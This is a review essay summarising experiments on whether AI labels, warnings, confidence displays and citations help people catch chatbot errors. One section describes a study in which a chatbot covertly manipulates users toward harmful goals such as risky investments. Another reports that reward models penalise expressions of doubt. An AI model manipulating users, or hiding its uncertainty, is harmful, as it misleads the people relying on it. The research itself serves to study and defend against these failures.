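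In one experiment, 96 people rated AI answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers and 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as the doctors' advice (3.68). In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time, so an AI label would have given them new information.

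The researchers randomly told 100 other people that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels generally made little difference. The main exception was that people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers less when correctly told that AI had written them than when told that a doctor had (p = .013). For low-accuracy AI answers, there was no detectable difference in trust between these two labels (p = .49).

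A helpful label would do the opposite, but the experiment is too small to establish this effect. Only about 33 people saw each label, and each rated ten answers of three different kinds. Finding a significant effect for one kind and not for another also doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

The way the answers were sorted is also a problem, because the physicians who sorted them seem to have known that they were reading AI answers. Six other physicians who rated the same material without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between AI and doctors. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their grade suggests, and the laypeople who accepted them may have been less mistaken than they appear. Shekar and colleagues interpret the difference between the two groups of physicians as a bias against AI. If they are right, a label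 can affect even experts' judgments of accuracy.

### What happens to content without a label

On social media and in news, only some items carry labels, so readers may read meaning into a missing one. Research on fact-checking found that when some false stories carry a warning, readers find the stories without one more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

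It is reasonable for readers to trust unlabeled posts slightly more when AI-made posts are labeled. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 posts are human-made and 10% of those are false, while 30% of the 100 AI-made posts are false. Without labels, readers should expect any post to be false 12% of the time. With accurate labels, they should expect 30% of labeled posts and 10% of unlabeled posts to be false. But readers would then also put slightly more trust in the 90 false posts that people made, which outnumber the 30 false ones from AI.

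In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people in the groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabeled, human-made images (p = .002). They had no good reason to trust these posts more, because unlabeled posts were false just as often as labeled ones. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the platform labels everything false, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as using a real photograph out of context.

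Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with headlines and didn't find it. In their second experiment, putting AI labels on some headlines raised ratings of the unlabeled ones by 0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. This doesn't rule out a small gain, possibly as large as the 0.11 points by which the label lowered ratings of AI headlines. People may also draw stronger conclusions from a missing label on a picture, because a real picture seems to prove what it shows.

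Missing labels are likely to be common. Platforms can read the hidden data that some AI tools attach to images, but anyone can remove that data by taking a screenshot. In the group where a third of the labels were wrong, people still relied on them, and they believed more of the false claims with AI images than people who saw only correct labels. Someone who spreads fake images therefore has a reason to remove the label, and gains more from doing so when other people's images are labeled.

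If readers come to assume that unlabeled text is human, they may judge unlabeled AI-written text less critically. The EU exempts text under human editorial control from labeling, so some unlabeled articles will be largely AI-written. In *Label Over Logic*, people judged bad arguments less harshly when the arguments were labeled as human-written. A missing label might have a similar, weaker effect, but this is a guess, because nobody in that experiment saw labeled and unlabeled comments side by side.

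Most chatbots don't mix labeled and unlabeled replies, which may be one reason labels do so little there. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Customer service chatbots come closest to this situation, because a conversation can pass from an AI to an employee and back. If the company labels the AI only once, at the start, a customer may mistake a later AI reply for an employee's and trust it more than they should.

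## Whether warnings that the AI may be wrong work better

Unlike an AI label, a warning that the AI may be wrong gives readers a reason to doubt an answer. But like a label, a warning that appears under every reply can help people find the wrong ones only if it makes them examine each reply more carefully.

Bo and colleagues tested this with 400 American crowdworkers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. After giving each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the logic questions was equally likely to be right or wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

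One group saw plain advice, consisting of a recommendation and an explanation. A second saw the same advice followed by the reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth got an explanation from which they had to infer the recommendation. The table shows the results for the logic questions. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 200 disagreements between a person and the chatbot.

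| Version of the advice | RLR (right advice followed) | RSR (wrong advice rejected) | ARR | Right decisions of 200 if half the advice is right | Right decisions of 200 if 90% of the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 110 | 128 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 127 | 139 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 114 | 106 |
| Answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 121 | 117 |

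People who saw plain advice followed 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, so they were only 1.17 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice. With the reminder, they followed 71% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice, and the ratio rose to 1.62 (p = .04). The reminder did what a useful warning should do, leading people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

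Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject significantly more wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice. Neither version significantly improved ARR. If the measured rates are accurate, both would do more harm than good with a chatbot that is right in 90% of disagreements.

With the jars, the reminder lowered the average weight of advice (p = .03), meaning people moved less toward the chatbot's estimates, but it didn't clearly make them better at choosing which ones to follow. With reliance defined as moving more than halfway toward the advice, RLR fell from 0.80 to 0.74 and RSR rose from 0.39 to 0.47. ARR barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.38 (p = .4).

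One possible reason is that people could check answers to the logic questions but not the jellybean estimates. The researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources, so participants could "verify" an answer only by thinking about it again. That can reveal a flaw in the explanation of a logic question, but it doesn't help anyone count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar.

### How far to trust the logic result

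The roughly 100 people in each group answered two logic questions and saw about 100 pieces of wrong advice in total. The rise in RSR from 0.44 to 0.56 therefore amounts to about a dozen decisions. Tested separately, the change in RSR was borderline significant (p = .05) and the change in RLR was not significant (p = .2).

Bo and colleagues also compared ARR between the plain-advice group and each of three other versions of the advice. They did this once for the logic questions and at three thresholds for the jars, making twelve tests in all. Only the reminder's effect on logic was significant. If none of the versions had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the finding needs repeating.

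Because there were only two questions, the result may also be specific to them. For example, the wrong advice may have contained a flaw that was easy to find on a second reading.

The reminder didn't significantly improve people's final answers either. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a good decision in RSR even if the person's own answer is also wrong, so RSR can improve without more people answering correctly.

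Two other measurements, confidence and time spent on the advice, give mixed evidence about how the reminder worked. Across all groups, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. In the reminder group, confidence rose less when people followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice (p = .04), which suggests they had some sense of which advice was weak. But the reminder group spent hardly any more time on the advice than the plain group, which is surprising if the reminder made people check it.

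*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of content made up by language models, provides some support for general warnings. A warning made people rate fabricated content as less accurate without lowering their ratings of genuine content. Even with the warning, people detected only about 57% of major fabrications and 32% of minor ones. These are judgments of accuracy, so they don't show whether people would have relied less on the false content.

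### Teaching people about AI's mistakes

Giving users a longer explanation instead of a one-line reminder may not stop them from over-relying on AI. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. A control group read only a general introduction. Both groups then worked on eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

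Students who had read the full text followed 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the control group (p = .025). ARR would be about 1.3 with the lesson and 1.4 without it. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those of Bo and colleagues, because the students saw the recommendation before trying the puzzle themselves.

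The result seems to contradict the logic experiment, but the study included only 36 students. A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The lesson could therefore have reduced overreliance by as much as the reminder did, or increased it. The rise in underreliance is better supported, though its size is also very uncertain.

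The students may not have learned much about the chatbot's faults. Those who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest the students may have already known about these limitations. The lesson also didn't make students spend longer deciding whether to use a recommendation.

A warning can make people suspicious of a wrong answer, but it doesn't give them the skill to solve the problem themselves. Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times, and in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer to the puzzle.

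Practice may help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop where they practiced judging a chatbot's replies and improving their questions. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question they could use, but half of these questions left out important details and tended to produce poor replies.

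After using one of these poor questions, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether replies were correct, and scored modestly higher on the problems. They accepted fewer of the poor questions but about as many of the good ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious of everything.

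This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop pupils may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the lesson. Still, the workshop taught them what to do about a doubtful reply, which a warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not.

### Telling people how often the AI is right

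A warning that an AI "may be wrong" could mean that it errs once in a thousand answers or in most of them. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested a more precise warning in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. They guessed which one, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They earned a $3 bonus if one of their final answers, chosen at random, was right.

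The AI judged 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts correctly, depending on the group. Half of the groups learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch. The numbers in brackets are percentage-point changes from people's first guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% (−5) | 25% (+0.4) |
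| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% (−2) | 44% (+2) |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% (+10) | 46% (+10) |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often however inaccurate it was. On average, they expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Learning that it was less accurate than this corrected their overestimate and made them switch less, while learning that it was right 60% of the time barely changed how often they switched.

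With the worst AI, people who didn't know its accuracy finished five percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses, while those who knew it avoided this loss. But the informed group happened to start lower, so the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy (26% and 25%), and the benefit appears only when people are compared with their own first guesses. With the AI that was 40% accurate, the informed group also finished significantly more accurate than the uninformed one.

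Even in these favorable conditions, participants who were told that the AI was right only 20% of the time still switched to its answer in 14% of cases, although picking one of the three contestants at random would have been right more often. Participants also had unusually good information, because the stated accuracy described the same five transcripts they were judging. A company can publish its chatbot's average score on a test, but a user's own questions may be much easier or harder than the test's.

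People can use an accuracy figure to judge how much to rely on an AI overall, but not which answers to reject. The figure matters most when the AI is much worse than people expect, and does little to help them catch the occasional confident error from an AI that is usually right.

### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

A warning can also name a fault in a particular reply. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them toward a harmful goal. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward risky investments.

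About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a reply highlighted the relevant words, explained the tactic and named the hidden goal it might serve.

People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't (d = 0.50). Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim had a similar effect in the British policy experiment, though the warnings here also identified the replies that used pressure.

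The warnings lowered people's opinions of the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice. Ratings of how ethical it was fell by d = 0.85 and trust in its good intentions by d = 0.84, while intention to follow the advice fell by d = 0.52. Smith and colleagues treat this gap as descriptive, and it may partly reflect the questions asked. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulative would readily rate it less ethical, but may still find some of its advice useful. Participants reported only their intentions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed the advice.

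Every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether warnings would make people distrust an honest chatbot that the software tagged by mistake. This is a serious gap because such mistakes seem likely. The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded its tactic before writing each reply, and an outside company wouldn't have access to that plan.

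The researchers asked a language model to detect the tactics from the text alone. Its agreement with two human judges was only 0.010 to 0.106, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.352 to 0.486).

### Whether people stop noticing a constant warning

People may respond less and less to a warning they see every day, which psychologists call habituation. Smith and colleagues cite work by Anderson and colleagues on how the brain habituates to computer security warnings, and Bo and colleagues cite a review by Cvach of "alarm fatigue" with hospital monitors. It is reasonable to expect something similar with chatbots, but the size of the effect could be very different, because security warnings and alarms interrupt people, while a line of small print under a chat window may get little attention even at first.

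There is little direct evidence on AI warnings. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw the reminder only four times, in a session that typically took about ten minutes. The researchers say it isn't clear whether a fixed warning would keep working in everyday use. Smith and colleagues also measured the effects of their warnings in a single session.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports evidence of "banner blindness," in which people ignore a notice because they have seen so many like it. In the survey, 52 people read short passages and rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For passages about AI, the average rating was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 is not evidence that people had learned to ignore banners. The ratings are also doubtful, because people who were shown no disclaimer still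 rated its influence as moderate.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) did follow people in their everyday use of chatbots. They gave 45 frequent users a browser tool for two weeks. The tool used a second AI to read each exchange and flag possible problems, such as overconfidence, flattery or made-up facts, often highlighting the relevant passage. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of AI's potential harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behavior.

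That result suggests that people can notice a warning, find it useful and behave much as before. It isn't evidence of habituation, which would appear as an early change in behavior that later faded. With 45 users and only two weeks, the study could have missed modest changes.

People might also stop acting on a warning because they learn from experience that checking is rarely worth the time. Suppose checking a reply takes one minute. A user who checks everything spends ten minutes for each error found if the chatbot is wrong once in ten replies, and 100 minutes if it is wrong once in a hundred. As chatbots improve, a user could have good reason to ignore the constant warning on casual questions, and could then carry that habit over to a question about medicine.

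Changing the warning's wording or position might bring back people's attention, at least for a while, if they no longer notice it, but it won't help for long if they have learned that the warning is usually unnecessary. A long-running experiment could distinguish between these two explanations by giving some users a redesigned warning after several weeks and counting how often they checked replies before and after the change.

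Bo and colleagues suggest working warnings into the conversation in varied ways, or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Showing fewer warnings would give users more reason to take each one seriously, but the company would need a reliable way to tell which replies are likely to be wrong. The implied truth effect could also make replies without a warning seem more reliable than they are.

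## What uncertainty displays add, and why they miss confident errors

A company usually uses the language model that wrote a reply to help estimate how uncertain that reply is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, group the methods by whether they use word probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or the model's own statement of confidence.

Word probabilities, which Bo and colleagues used for their red highlighting, are a fairly good guide to correctness on multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is a single letter. They are a poor guide for full sentences because the model has to divide its probability among all the ways of phrasing the same fact, as Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. A model could give "Einstein died in 1955" a high probability and "Einstein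 passed away in 1955" a low one, although both are true.

Software measures agreement by asking the model the same question several times and grouping answers that mean the same thing. If eight of ten answers give 1955, the confidence is 80%. This method accounts for differences in phrasing but takes much more computation, since comparing every pair of ten answers requires 45 comparisons.

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. It might write "Confidence: 90%" after its answer or open with "I'm not sure, but." When Kapoor and colleagues tried this on open models, the figures were often far from the models' real accuracy and didn't improve with better models. After training on about a thousand answers graded right or wrong, a model could learn to estimate its accuracy better than the methods that involved no training.

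All of these methods measure how strongly a model favors an answer, and a model can strongly favor a false one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." The capital is Dodoma. A model that learned this mistake in training may give "Dar es Salaam" a high probability, repeat it in ten answers out of ten and report high confidence. None of the methods would then flag the error.

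### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

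expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second, so its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

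A confidence display can be well calibrated and still not help users find errors. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and puts "80% confident" on every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its users learn no more about any particular answer than they would from a fixed warning. To be useful, the chatbot must also give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

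A model's calibration can improve greatly while its AUC barely changes. One change that Kapoor and colleagues made to their training method cut calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that current models' main weakness is ranking their answers by how likely they are to be right. In the studies it reviews, AUC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut the error rate among the answers it still gives to 5%. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold about 23 of the 25 wrong ones and at least 38 of the 75 right ones. Most leading models instead answer nearly everything and make more errors.

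Calibration error also doesn't measure everything that matters when a model works as an agent, repeatedly deciding whether to act, look for evidence or ask for help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration failures are especially clear in this setting. An overconfident agent may act on a mistake before any user sees an uncertainty display.

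### What people infer when a reply shows no doubt

Many chatbot replies contain no expression of confidence or doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, multiple-choice questions. Unless the prompt encouraged the models to express confidence or doubt, only about 5% of their answers did so. When the models used confident phrases, they were wrong 47% of the time. These figures may not describe today's models, but the researchers also tested how people read the phrases, and that result doesn't depend on the model.

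In one experiment, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries and only the first words of an AI's reply to each. They could rely on the reply or choose to look up the answer later. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened confidently, with words such as "I'm certain it's", and also when it opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is". They apparently took the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence.

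Training may partly explain why chatbots leave doubt out of their replies. Companies often train chatbots using a "reward model", which learns to predict people's ratings of replies. Zhou and colleagues found that an open-source reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and phrases expressing doubt −1.86. In the ratings used to train that model, people had also chosen texts expressing doubt slightly less often than other texts. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to express less doubt.

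A model may therefore have a useful estimate of its own accuracy that never reaches the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

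Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers had the models write "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure," people's confidence fell as intended. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

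However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Expressions of doubt made people more accurate in an experiment where they answered yes-or-no questions and could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult medical questions. Most participants saw replies from an AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. One group saw plain replies. In another, half of the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems." A third group saw impersonal hedges such as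 "It's not clear, but it seems."

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. People who had no AI scored 74.2%, so first-person hedges roughly made up for the harm done by an AI that was wrong half the time. But if the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had treated right and wrong replies as they did here, people shown replies without hedges would have scored about 83%, and people without AI about 77%.

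Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. This lets us see how people responded to wrong replies that carried no hedge. The table gives estimates, from an exploratory analysis, of how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| Reply | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI shown (for comparison) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
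| Plain replies only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% |

People who saw first-person hedges on some replies also seem to have become warier of wrong replies without hedges (56.4% agreement, compared with 67.0% in the plain group). Agreement with unhedged errors did not change in the impersonal group. One possible reason for the difference is that participants more often took "I'm not sure" to mean that the AI itself was limited, and "it's not clear" to mean that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. Learning that an AI is limited gives people a reason to doubt its other replies too.

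First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.25 for plain replies), so companies have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

A phrase tested in one chatbot can also have a different effect in another. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's," when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded doubtful. Adding "I'm happy to help!" before the phrase slightly increased reliance, although the greeting had nothing to do with accuracy.

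### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long reply can contain one doubtful claim among several solid ones, so it seems sensible to mark the doubtful one. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI answered half of the questions correctly, and people could open its links or search the web.

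One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed with AI overall | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
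|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Claims and arguments | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether its answer was right or wrong, and left accuracy unchanged. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. If a few words are red, readers may assume the software has verified the rest, when it has only calculated that those words were likely to come next.

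The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People opened links for 31.8% of questions with the diagram, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. People with the diagram searched the web more often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%). In the group with no display, checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

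None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The percentages were stated by the AI, and the researchers didn't adjust them to match its real accuracy. Better estimates might have helped more. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always lead to the right answer. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

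The displays also differed in ways other than level of detail. The shading used word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used stated confidence. The diagram also reorganized the answer into an argument. The experiment compares three realistic designs, but it can't show that marking smaller parts of an answer always increases agreement.

### When a wrong answer carries a high-confidence label

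A display can also state confidence, which may make a confident error more convincing. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot reply about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some replies were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day when the correct reply gave 100 mg. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the reply was right.

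Marking a reply "high confidence" raised its perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, with no sign that the effect differed between right and wrong replies. Actual correctness made almost the same difference (3.62 for wrong replies and 3.77 for right ones). So, on average, a wrong reply marked "high confidence" would seem about as accurate as a right one marked "low confidence." Both effects are small, and participants only rated the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have acted on them.

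Warren and colleagues interviewed eight other people and found that they interpreted "confidence" differently. Some took 85% to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A user who believed this would not check a wrong answer that was displayed with high confidence.

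### The errors without a flag

A display can help overall and still make confident errors more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and users follow 80% of the answers, whether right or wrong. The company then adds a display that flags 25 answers as doubtful, including 12 of the wrong ones. Users now follow 40% of the flagged answers and 95% of the others.

| Answers | Number | Followed without display | Followed with display |
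|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, flagged | 12 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Wrong, unflagged | 8 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Right, flagged | 13 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Right, unflagged | 67 | 53.6 | 63.7 |
| All wrong answers | 20 | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| All right answers | 80 | 64.0 | 68.9 |

This display improves decisions overall, because users follow fewer wrong answers and more right ones. But they also trust unflagged answers more, so they follow 7.6 of the eight errors the display misses, up from 6.4. As with unlabeled posts, the extra trust is partly reasonable, because 11% of unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

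Confident errors become more dangerous whenever people follow unflagged answers more often than they did before the display. Whether the total number of followed errors still falls depends on the share of errors that the display catches, s. With the rates in the example, it falls if

s × (0.80 − 0.40) > (1 − s) × (0.95 − 0.80)

which means the display must flag more than about 27% of the errors. The one in the example flags 60%. If it flagged only four of the 20 errors, users would follow 16.8 wrong answers, more than the 16 they followed without it.

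A simple count also treats all errors as equally harmful. Someone who follows a flagged answer about a drug dose may do so cautiously, perhaps after asking a pharmacist, but may follow an unflagged one without checking. In the example, users follow 4.8 fewer flagged errors and 1.2 more unflagged ones. If an unflagged error does more than four times as much harm as a flagged one, total harm from wrong answers rises.

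The company could flag more answers to catch more errors, but with current models it would also flag many more right answers. If confidence scores follow bell curves, the display in the example has an AUC of about 0.8, which is within the range that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports. To catch 17 of the 20 errors instead of 12, a display with the same AUC would have to flag about 34 of the 80 right answers. About half of all replies would then carry a flag, and users might start to ignore it.

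The jump from 80% to 95% is an assumption, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues doesn't support it for wrong answers. Participants who saw hedges on some replies agreed with unhedged wrong answers no more often than participants who saw only plain replies. But the hedges were random, and participants had only eight questions and no feedback, so they had little chance to learn what a missing hedge meant. People might come to trust unhedged answers more if the display were reliable and they had more practice with it.

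In another part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues had people answer 50 questions with an AI and told them after each one whether their decision had been right. When the AI sounded confident only on right answers, people relied on its confident replies 94% of the time in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds. Relying on confident replies was the best policy in that game, but the same habit would leave people exposed to a real chatbot's confident errors.

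For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was perfectly reliable for the remaining 30. People in this group made the right decision in 86% of those later rounds, compared with 98% for people who had instead seen the AI give five correct answers with needlessly low confidence. Each group had only 25 members, and all the questions were about capital cities. If the result holds more widely, a few early confident errors could make people worse at using an uncertainty display even after the company has fixed it.

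## Whether source citations help people catch errors

Unlike most uncertainty displays, a source citation lets readers check an answer against something outside the model. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes an answer from Google's AI search that recommended a booster vaccine every ten years for people aged 19 to 26. The cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. A reader who opened the link could have found the mistake, however confident the answer sounded.

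To catch an error through a citation, a reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage, see that it doesn't support the claim, and change their answer. Some readers drop out at each step. If a quarter of the readers given a wrong answer open the source, and 70% get through each of the other three steps, then 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 9%, correct the error. The rest also see the citation, which may make them trust the answer more.

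### What citations do to trust

Li and Aral tested several designs in 2024 on 4,927 US adults. Each person read answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7 and also asked how willing people were to share the answer with a friend.

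Everyone saw the same wording, taken from Google's AI search. One group learned that AI had created the answers. Another saw them formatted as ordinary Google results and read that AI had not created them. Each of the other four groups saw AI answers with one addition: clickable references, colored highlighting, Google's explanation of how its AI search works, or the percentage of users who had supposedly found such information helpful. References, highlighting and user feedback each had two versions, and people in those groups saw both on different answers.

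| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result, compared with plain AI answer | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| References, compared with plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Highlighting, compared with plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation, compared with plain AI answer | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| User feedback, compared with plain AI answer | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| One bad reference, compared with all valid | −0.021 | −0.008 |
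| Orange highlighting only, compared with green and orange | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Negative feedback, compared with positive | −0.213 | −0.286 |

People trusted the answers less when they believed AI had created them, as in many of the earlier rating experiments. But the difference was tiny (0.043 points), and it wasn't statistically significant in a stricter test. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times, chance alone often produced a gap this large (p = .272). The drop in willingness to share was significant in this test (p = .024), as were the effects of references and highlighting.

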